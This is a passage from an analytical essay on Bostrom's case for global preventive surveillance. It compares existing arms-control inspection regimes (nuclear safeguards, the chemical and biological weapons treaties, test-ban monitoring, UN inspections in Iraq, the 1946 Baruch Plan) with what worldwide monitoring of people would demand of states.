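Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He says such a power would meet the need for global governance, though its means might not be fully legitimate, and he does not recommend it. Its main advantage is speed, since international agreements can take decades and he thinks a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond.

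The remark is hard to dispute logically, because no state can hold out if one state can force all the others to monitor their people. Bostrom himself observes in a note that a power with such an advantage would presumably already amount to a weak or latent form of global governance. The remark is therefore less helpful than it first appears. It assumes that any holdout can be forced to comply, and doesn't explain how a superpower would gain the dominance to do so.

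The United States came closest to being able to force other states to comply between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but it still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. In mid-1948 it had only about 50 bombs, none of them assembled. Today it accounts for more than a third of world military spending, but eight other states have nuclear weapons. In 1994, before North Korea had tested a bomb, President Clinton's government considered bombing the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Military planners expected that a war could cause some 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months.

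The arithmetic from the single-state argument gives a rough idea of the risk from nuclear-armed holdouts. Suppose a superpower brought everyone under surveillance except the people of China, Russia and North Korea. About 1.58 billion people would remain outside, including 1,580 potential attackers, and the yearly chance of a successful attack would be 79 per cent even if nobody moved to those countries. If only North Korea held out, the chance would be 2.6 per cent. The 79 per cent figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because China and Russia already watch their people closely and have their own reasons to stop private attackers. But the superpower would then have to rely on their police rather than its own dominance.

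Imposing surveillance on a country without nuclear weapons would also be a huge task. Bombing can destroy a reactor, but it can't make local officials monitor surveillance feeds and act on what they see. A common rule of thumb among military planners is that an occupying force needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iran, with some 90 million people, that comes to 1.8 million, whereas the United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. The option isn't available now, but it may become more practical if robots and automated surveillance one day reduce the number of people needed.

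Even a superpower able to pressure, spy on and use force against the states that stay outside would have to stay willing to do so for decades. In 2026 the US Congress could not agree to renew a surveillance power that presidents of both parties had valued. A superpower would also be exempt from its own scheme, because nobody could inspect its weapons laboratories without its consent. At least one state programme could therefore survive even if every other state disarmed.

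The most dangerous time might be before the superpower was fully dominant. Rivals that expected to lose their independence would have a reason to build more weapons or attack while they still could. The harm they expected from waiting, D in the earlier first-strike formula, would be high, so they would attack at a lower level of suspicion. An attempt to close the last gaps in surveillance by force could therefore cause the kind of war between states that Bostrom wants global governance to prevent.

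## What existing inspection treaties require of states

Nearly every government has agreed, usually without being threatened, to let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive factories. The terms of those agreements are the best evidence of how much access states will grant voluntarily and how much they insist on withholding.

The table compares five arrangements. The IAEA inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. The nuclear test ban treaty has a working network of sensors, although it is not in force. Iraq had to accept UN inspections after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

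| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear test ban | Iraq, 1991–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is watched | Uranium, plutonium and thorium, and the plants that handle them | Toxic chemicals, their ingredients and the plants that make them | Nothing, though states send in yearly forms | Signs of explosions anywhere on earth | Weapons, factories, documents and imports |
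| Where inspectors may go, and at what notice | Declared sites, at a day to a week; related places at 2 to 24 hours if the state has accepted wider access | Declared plants, mostly at 2 to 5 days; anywhere else at 12 hours if another member asks | Nowhere | Nowhere until the treaty takes effect | Anywhere, without notice |
| What the state may refuse | Wider access, and individual inspectors | A view of unrelated secrets, but not the inspection itself | Everything | To send data from its stations | Nothing |
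| How it may leave | 3 months' notice | 90 days' notice | 3 months' notice | 6 months' notice, once in force | It could not |
| Who judges a breach | The IAEA's 35-member board | The OPCW's 41-member council and the conference of all members | The Security Council, if a member complains | Each government for itself | The Security Council |
| What may follow | Referral to the Security Council | Loss of voting rights, or referral to the UN | An investigation, unless a permanent member vetoes it | Nothing under the treaty | Sanctions and air strikes |

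### Counting plutonium

The Baruch Plan of 1946, which proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear work, failed, and governments later settled for a more modest arrangement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons, and all other members promise not to acquire them. These other members must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let it check the declaration. The five nuclear-armed members accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and inspectors visit only particular plants in those countries.

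Nearly all states have safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which had them in force with 191 states in June 2025. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, only four states without nuclear weapons lacked a comprehensive safeguards agreement at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan.

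Inspectors check a declaration in much the same way as an auditor checks a warehouse. They calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The answer should be zero, apart from measurement error. Inspectors weigh containers, take samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits.

The IAEA (2022) uses a "significant quantity" to decide how large a loss of nuclear material matters. This is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for some waste during manufacture. Critics think they are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium and an experienced designer could probably use less.

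A loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, one significant quantity, is much harder to detect in a large factory than in a small store. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year, about what Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to handle, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors want to catch 95 per cent of diversions with a false alarm rate of only 5 per cent, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard errors, which is 264 kilograms or 33 significant quantities. If they strike a balance every month instead, they can detect a sudden loss of about 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. To detect smaller losses, they have to rely on cameras, seals and constant presence.

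The IAEA also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's assumption that the state already has the necessary facilities and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. On that assumption, plutonium metal takes about 7 to 10 days to convert, and plutonium in spent fuel takes one to three months. The usual goals are to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and three months for spent fuel. A state that had made these preparations could therefore finish a bomb before the agency's target date for detecting the diversion.

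Safeguards therefore work better as a deterrent than as an alarm. A government that expects inspectors to discover a theft within a month has to be ready for sanctions or an attack soon afterwards, whether or not it finishes the bomb. That reasoning would not apply to the apocalyptic residual, and a warning that came three weeks late would be useless against them.

### Looking for what states do not declare

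The early inspections were designed mainly to check that a state's declaration was correct, and they were much worse at finding out whether it was complete. Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s. It belonged to the NPT and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre, but it carried on secret work in other buildings there. *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, published by the American non-profit NTI, describes how the discovery of Iraq's programme, along with events in South Africa and North Korea, convinced the agency it needed stronger tools.

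The Additional Protocol of 1997 is a separate agreement that each state may accept or decline. It requires a government to report on uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see any part of a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which may reveal enrichment or plutonium work from years before.

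This still falls far short of a right to search anywhere. The agency may not use such visits to routinely check a state's reports. At a place the state has not declared, inspectors may ask only to take environmental samples, and if the government cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to meet their request nearby or by other means. The government can also cover equipment or close certain rooms to inspectors to protect commercial secrets.

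The difference in access affects what the agency can conclude. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the agency found that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. Another 61 states had also accepted the protocol, but the agency could vouch only for their declared material because it had not finished looking for undeclared work. At the end of that year, 47 more states had ordinary safeguards but no protocol, so the agency had little means of looking for secret activities there.

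All this is fairly cheap. The IAEA department responsible has somewhat under a thousand staff, fewer than 300 of them field inspectors, and costs between €160 million and €180 million a year from the regular budget, plus donations. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. That is equivalent to about 38 people on duty worldwide each day. So few inspectors can do the job only because bomb material is rare and hard to make, and nearly all of it is in places the agency knows about.

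### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared separating plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times and was hiding the rest. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like disguised waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a "special inspection" of two sites, a power it had hardly ever used. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the treaty.

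A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave at three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and nobody else has to agree. North Korea gave notice, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

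That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days of its notice in 1993. Other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was legally valid. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. Inspectors were back at the reactor site from 2007 until April 2009, and since then the agency has had to follow the programme largely by satellite. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists readiness to return at North Korea's request as one of the agency's aims.

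The inspectors caught a false declaration within months from a few samples, and the board reported it, but the steps that were supposed to follow all failed. Governments have since tried to make leaving the treaty less attractive. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed while still a member, and some suppliers now demand a right to take back equipment if the buyer leaves. Neither measure stops a government that already has what it needs. A government can also keep inspectors out without leaving the treaty, as Iran has done at its bombed sites.

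### Chemical weapons and the unused right to inspect anywhere

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Unlike the NPT, the convention applies the same rules to all members, so the United States and Russia had to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watched. By July 2023, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

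The OPCW also inspects ordinary industrial plants, because many ingredients of nerve agents have peaceful uses. Plants that handle the more dangerous commercial chemicals get 48 hours' notice, and most others get 120 hours. Before the Covid pandemic, the organization inspected about 240 industrial sites a year, out of nearly 5,000 subject to inspection. That works out to about one visit per site every twenty years, although inspectors went to the riskier sites more often.

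Under the treaty, any member that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members, 31 out of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours.

The accused state can still delay the inspection. It is entitled to at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land, and it has up to 108 hours after they land before it must let them past the perimeter. A secret laboratory might therefore have five days to clean up. That is too little time to remove every trace of a nerve-agent factory, but five people with a few flasks could move to another city by the first evening. Once the inspectors are inside, the government can cover displays, switch off computers and limit how many rooms they see, provided that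 it tries to answer their concerns by other means.

No government has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser would have to reveal something about its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent. The accused could also demand to see a military base in the accuser's country in return. Defenders of the provision argue that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating, which may be true, but the threat becomes less believable after almost thirty years without use. The United States weakened the threat further in 1998, when Congress passed a law allowing the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Other countries could reasonably claim the same exception.

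### Syria's declaration

Syria shows what inspectors can do when a state's declaration is untruthful. In August 2013 a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria avoided them by joining the convention and declaring about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The effort to eliminate the declared weapons was remarkably successful. Foreign ships removed the most dangerous chemicals during a civil war, and companies and a specially equipped American ship destroyed them.

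Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and found signs of nerve agents and activities that Syria had not mentioned. Syria repeatedly amended the declaration, often after the experts had confronted it with evidence. The experts eventually raised 26 issues, and 19 were still open when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In April 2017, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

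In 2021 the OPCW's other members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before. The suspension had little visible effect, but Assad's overthrow had much more. The OPCW's director visited Damascus two months after the overthrow, and his staff now suspect that more than a hundred sites may have been involved, compared with the 26 that Syria had declared. In October 2025 the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it welcomed the new government's cooperation as a change from its predecessor's concealment. In the Senate testimony *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, given in March 2026, senior American official DiNanno (2026) was still talking about destroying the remnants of Assad's programme.

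### A biological treaty without inspectors

When governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention around 1970, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States had just given up its own biological weapons and thought they had little military use, so Western governments accepted a ban with no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first complaint to the Council in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

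The Biological Weapons Convention has a secretariat of about four people. Members are supposed to report yearly on their high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and defence programmes, but many don't, and nobody has the authority to check the reports that arrive. In the Carnegie Endowment commentary *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) likens the treaty to a gentleman's agreement.

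Checking compliance would be difficult even if governments allowed it. The convention rests on the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the negotiations, explains that members may hold dangerous biological material only for permitted purposes, and only in types and quantities that fit those purposes. The ban therefore covers pathogens nobody has invented yet, but an inspector has to judge why a scientist has a material. Inspectors also cannot rely on a threshold quantity, like the 8 kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards, because a few cells can grow into tonnes.

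Governments came fairly close to creating an inspectorate for the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1995 they negotiated a legally binding protocol with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. Supporters replied that it would at least make cheating riskier. Both claims are plausible. The Soviet Union hid its weapons programme inside a civilian drug company. Inspectors might have visited the company without recognizing its purpose, but they would have had a better chance of detecting the programme than foreign governments with no access.

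CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. But the treaty's influence is hard to separate from military planners' doubts that the weapons were useful.

### The draft of 2026

In 2022 the members set up a working group to look for ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. The group decides by consensus, so any of the almost 190 member states can block the result. Its last session is set for 7 to 11 December 2026. The members' annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December, and a review conference is due in 2027.

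Progress was slow for three years. According to CBW Events (2025), the chairman estimated at the end of the December 2025 session that delegates had agreed on about half of the draft. One delegation spent so long on details that observers could not tell whether it was being careful or stalling. The annual meeting that followed lasted only a day because Russia blocked the agenda.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the text. This figure is less encouraging than it looks. All the agreement is provisional, and a state can go back on any paragraph if the whole document fails. On the first day of the August session, delegates reopened several paragraphs they had already settled in private. The remaining text also contains the most difficult disputes:

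- Exports. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, while exporters want to keep the decision to themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes this as still deeply contested.
- Consensus. Delegates disagree about whether the new bodies should also need everyone's agreement, and whether the annual meeting may take decisions between review conferences, which are five years apart.
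- Verification. In February the United States wanted future talks to concentrate on the bans on making and keeping weapons. Others wanted them to cover the whole treaty, including the promise to share peaceful technology. By August delegates had settled most of the list of topics, but not whether to mention legally binding measures.
- Money. The United States objected to letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for assistance.

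CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, although the United States was the holdout on some points.

The draft would not create any inspectors, even if delegates agreed on every word. It would set up a scientific advisory body, an assistance scheme, and another working group to discuss compliance and verification after 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, still thought agreement was possible, but warned in August that without it the process risked "imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

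### The promise of verification by AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This sounded like a major change, because the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001.

Little has come of it so far. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a specialist disarmament blog, reports that the United States published no plan and submitted no paper to the December talks. Instead, it held a lunchtime event, and its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included the question "What exactly is AI?" The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, spot worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. On verification, he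 said only that AI might eventually support it, and he did not mention AI when he returned to the subject at the end of his speech.

In March 2026 DiNanno told the Senate that officials were trying to make the system a reality "in the very near term". That month, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, noted that nobody had yet used AI tools even to support reporting under the convention. The United States and Germany held another event at the August session. According to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, some practical uses would come soon, and others once the models were more mature and the necessary data more available.

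The main obstacle is a shortage of data, which better models will not fix. An AI system can compare a laboratory's purchases with its stated work only if someone provides information on both. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, says that such a system cannot create a verification regime that the convention's members have not agreed to, though it could help them use the information they already share better.

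Researchers are still working on the technical side. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a project in Hamburg that trains software to recognize the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in a factory. The software would raise an alarm if somebody substituted a strain that made something harmful, and the company would not have to reveal its process. If that works, it would weaken one of the main American objections of 2001. Another group, from VERTIC and King's College London, used a method from nuclear safeguards to map the steps from obtaining a pathogen to making a weapon. They listed what an outsider could observe at each step and found important gaps in what the present yearly reports would reveal.

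### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the only one of these arrangements whose monitoring can detect a violation without anyone entering the country. Its network will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete, and about nine tenths are already working. Seismometers record tremors, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, other instruments detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and filters catch radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to Vienna, and all signatory states can see the results.

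The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon consistent with an explosion in North Korea. The network works even though the treaty is not in force, because governments agreed to build and pay for it in advance. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but kept its stations running.

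The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network is less reliable for very small or muffled explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly carried out a small test in June 2020, which China denied. The organization that runs the network had recorded two tiny tremors, 12 seconds apart, but could not tell from them what had happened. Inspectors could settle such a dispute by searching the area, but they can't go until the treaty takes effect.

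A similar network for detecting biological weapons would be very attractive because it would need little cooperation from the suspect. But a nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a culture growing in a flask produces no comparable signal. Sensors in sewage or at airports may detect an outbreak early, but only after somebody has released the pathogen.

### Iraq after its defeat

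The UN inspections of Iraq went much further than any treaty. In April 1991 the Security Council made them a condition of the ceasefire and kept sanctions in place until Iraq had disarmed. A special commission, UNSCOM, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA covered the nuclear programme. Inspectors could go anywhere without warning, copy or seize documents, install cameras, and fly over the country in helicopters and an American spy plane.

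Iraq obstructed the inspections anyway. In September 1991 Iraqi troops held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after the inspectors found papers on the design of a nuclear weapon. UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, and the IAEA dismantled what remained of the nuclear programme.

The biological programme took longest to find, even with these powers. For four years Iraq denied having one. The inspectors' best evidence was trade records showing that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this would have lasted them almost two centuries. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 it admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. It admitted loading them into bombs and missiles only after Saddam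 Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August.

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not admit a successor for almost four years. Soon after the strikes, newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. Iraq had used this accusation for years as an excuse to obstruct inspectors, and it turned out to be partly true. This gives other governments good reason to be wary of admitting inspectors.

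By the time UNSCOM left, Iraq probably had no significant weapons stocks. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991, without keeping proper records. UNSCOM's inspections were the most intrusive ever attempted, yet inspectors could establish only that many weapons were gone, not that none were left. The Security Council could demand such access only because Iraq had just lost a war, and even then its permanent members were divided within a few years over whether to continue.

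### Materials and people

These inspectors all monitor plutonium, chemicals, factories or tremors. The nuclear precedent is much less useful for preventive surveillance than it first appears, because preventive surveillance would monitor people.

Inspectors can detect missing material without knowing anyone's intent. If a store held 40 kilograms of plutonium last month and holds 32 today, something is wrong. Officers watching people have no similar measurement, so when someone reads about viruses, buys an incubator and rents a garage, they have to guess whether that person is planning an attack, studying or brewing beer. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same problem because it bans purposes rather than substances, and unlike the nuclear and chemical treaties, it has no inspectors.

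Inspection treaties also cover far fewer targets than preventive surveillance would have to. The IAEA can cover the world by monitoring about 1,300 sites because states tell it where to look. Bostrom's attackers could be any of 8.2 billion people, and governments can't declare these attackers, or the garages they might work in, without knowing who they are.

Inspection treaties mostly do not cover private life. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most intrusive, but it lets a government take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it admits a challenge inspection. In the United States, inspectors may therefore need a warrant if the owner objects. Iraq is the only country where foreign inspectors gained much power to question individuals. When inspectors returned there in 2002, the Security Council authorized them to interview scientists without Iraqi officials present, and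 to take the scientists and their families abroad for the interviews. Few scientists agreed to talk alone, and none went abroad. They presumably feared for the relatives who would have stayed behind.

The treaties are more helpful where a plot depends on something scarce. Investigators found Iraq's biological programme by comparing its purchases with its known needs. The same method might reveal a smaller laboratory if it had to buy unusual equipment or made-to-order DNA. Such checks would cover a few thousand suppliers, and governments have accepted comparable ones for chemicals. They would not help against a bomb made of common materials such as glass, metal and a battery.

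## What worldwide monitoring of people would require of states

Inspectors who look for missing plutonium or nerve agents need access to a few thousand places, but a system that monitored people would need access to homes, barracks and ministries everywhere, and would have to keep it when governments changed. States would have to meet seven requirements. Governments have accepted limited versions of most of these, usually among allies or on a narrow subject, but the one serious attempt to combine several, in 1946, failed.

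### Seven demands

Worldwide monitoring of people would require states to give up the right to withdraw. If a state could leave at three months' notice, it could join, learn how the monitoring worked and then leave. Each government would therefore have to bind its successors, including any that voters elected in order to withdraw. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a partial precedent because it has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea tried to leave it in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that every other party would have to agree. North Korea is still a party, but its membership has done little for its citizens' civil rights. Membership does not guarantee access for inspectors either. The IAEA stopped all its field checks in Iran in February 2026, the month the second war began, although Iran still belonged to the non-proliferation treaty (IAEA, 2026).

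Every government would have to monitor its people to a common minimum standard, and would lose the right to decide how much privacy to allow them. In 2006 the European Union adopted a much milder measure, a directive requiring telephone and internet companies to keep records of who had contacted whom for at least six months. Constitutional courts in Romania, Germany and the Czech Republic struck down the national laws implementing it, and in 2014 the EU's own court annulled the directive. Governments have been more willing to agree on surveillance of travellers. In December 2017 the UN Security Council ordered all states to develop the ability to collect and analyse airline passengers' booking records.

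Military laboratories employ many of the people best able to make a weapon of mass destruction, so outsiders would also need to see inside those laboratories and the intelligence services that guard them. A government that agreed would show possible enemies how it defends itself. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States let each other's inspectors into missile bases, and each kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. But no government has voluntarily opened its intelligence service to foreign inspectors.

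Governments would have to share raw recordings, because a government that shared only summaries could leave out whatever embarrassed it. Britain and the United States agreed in March 1946 to exchange intercepted messages, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined them. But that agreement covered foreign communications, not the partners' own. European police forces are more cautious with their own citizens' data. When one force searches another country's DNA database, it first learns only whether there is a match and must request the name separately.

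An outside body would need the power to order an arrest or a raid within hours. A state that accepted this would give up its exclusive authority to enforce the law at home, which is close to the core of what makes it a state. The European Commission can already send inspectors unannounced into companies it suspects of fixing prices, and since 2021 a European prosecutor's office has directed investigations of fraud against the EU budget in more than 20 countries. Both depend on local police if somebody resists. The International Criminal Court also depends on local police, and Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest President Putin when he visited in September 2024, even though the court had issued a warrant for him.

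An international body would have to judge breaches without any state holding a veto, so a state could lose a case about its own security. Large powers accepted this for trade in 1995. World Trade Organization rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject them. The United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and since December 2019 a losing state has been able to avoid a final ruling by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. The IAEA's board also decides by vote. *IAEA Board Refers Iran to UNSC for the First Time* (Financial News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. But any punishment would have to come from the Council, where the veto still applies.

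Finally, somebody would need the power to enforce a decision against a great power, which would no longer make the final decisions about its own defence. For a "safe first strike", Bostrom suggests that a global institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, and might keep an arsenal of its own in case one of them cheated. Great powers sometimes give way on smaller matters, as when President Bush lifted American steel tariffs in December 2003 after a trade ruling and a European threat to retaliate. They behave differently when they think their security is at stake. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

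### The atomic plan of 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government had promised to seek a way to control them internationally. A committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, turned to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity authority, led them, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was their expert.

Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* records the consultants' unanimous conclusion that a ban on atomic weapons would give no security if it relied on inspectors alone. Their reasons bear directly on the surveillance of people. Work on power stations and bombs is much the same through most stages, so inspectors would constantly have to judge a government's good faith. Inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on. Good scientists would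 not want a dreary job looking for evidence of cheating.

The consultants cited an estimate that one uranium enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors, about as many as the IAEA now has in the field worldwide. These inspectors would have to question people of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anybody else would. Such inspection would have been a small version of preventive surveillance, and the consultants counted it as an argument against relying on inspection.

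The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than individual nations, own and run all the dangerous activities: uranium and thorium mining, the plants that made bomb material, and research on explosives. Nations could still do other research and run the safer kinds of reactor under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because an enrichment plant run by anyone other than the Authority would be a violation whatever its purpose.

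An international body might control a few biological technologies through ownership, for example by owning every machine that makes DNA to order. This would not work for a weapon that someone could make from common materials, because the body could not own every kitchen and garage. That kind of weapon is the case that leads Bostrom to consider monitoring everyone.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on it, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. His speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for swift and certain penalties for offences such as illegally possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Individuals could also be punished,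 on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. He said there must be "no veto" to protect states that broke their promises, because penalties had to come quickly. He thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a plant on its territory might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

Removing the veto would have changed who could authorize a punishment, but not who could carry it out. If the Soviet Union had seized a plant, other countries would still have had to fight the Soviet army to get it back.

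### The Soviet objections and the order of steps

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different treaty. It would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect. Measures to check compliance would follow.

Gromyko explained his objections at length two years later, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He said that an authority that could own and manage plants and decide who built new ones would put part of the Soviet economy under foreign control, and that in practice American industrialists and bankers would run it. He also argued that without the veto, a simple majority would decide on sanctions, and the United States would dictate its votes. His argument was partly propaganda, but most UN members did side with the United States. On 30 December 1946,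 the UN's atomic commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946).

In June 1947 the Soviet government offered limited inspection, with periodic visits to mines and atomic plants, access to stockpiles, and special investigations of suspected breaches. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had approved inspection in principle the previous November, but only by inspectors working within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

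The two governments also disagreed about what should happen first. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that the Authority start by taking control of raw materials. The United States would hand over its plants, bombs and secrets in stages, and the consultants pointed out that it would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. To Moscow this looked like a trap, because foreigners would survey Soviet uranium while America kept its bombs, and if the agreement then collapsed, the Soviet Union would have given away its secrets for nothing. Gromyko's proposed sequence put the same risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

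States could avoid having to go first by acting at the same time. After the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, an American delegate told the General Assembly that nuclear fuel would be removed from American and Soviet weapons at exactly the same moment, according to a United Nations record. This works only if each side knows how many weapons the other has.

It is possible that neither government wanted an agreement, which makes the failure weaker evidence against international control. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given the bomb up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes a growing American belief that the United States could keep its monopoly.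 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets would need one or two decades to build a bomb, but they needed three more years. A better plan might have failed too, but even governments that sincerely wanted to agree would face the problem of who goes first.

Compliance would be harder to verify for surveillance than for nuclear arms control. Two nuclear powers could at least try to count each other's bombs. If almost two hundred governments promised to switch on their cameras on the same day, each would have to trust that the others had left no building unwatched, but the cameras are supposed to establish exactly that.

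### Openness and security

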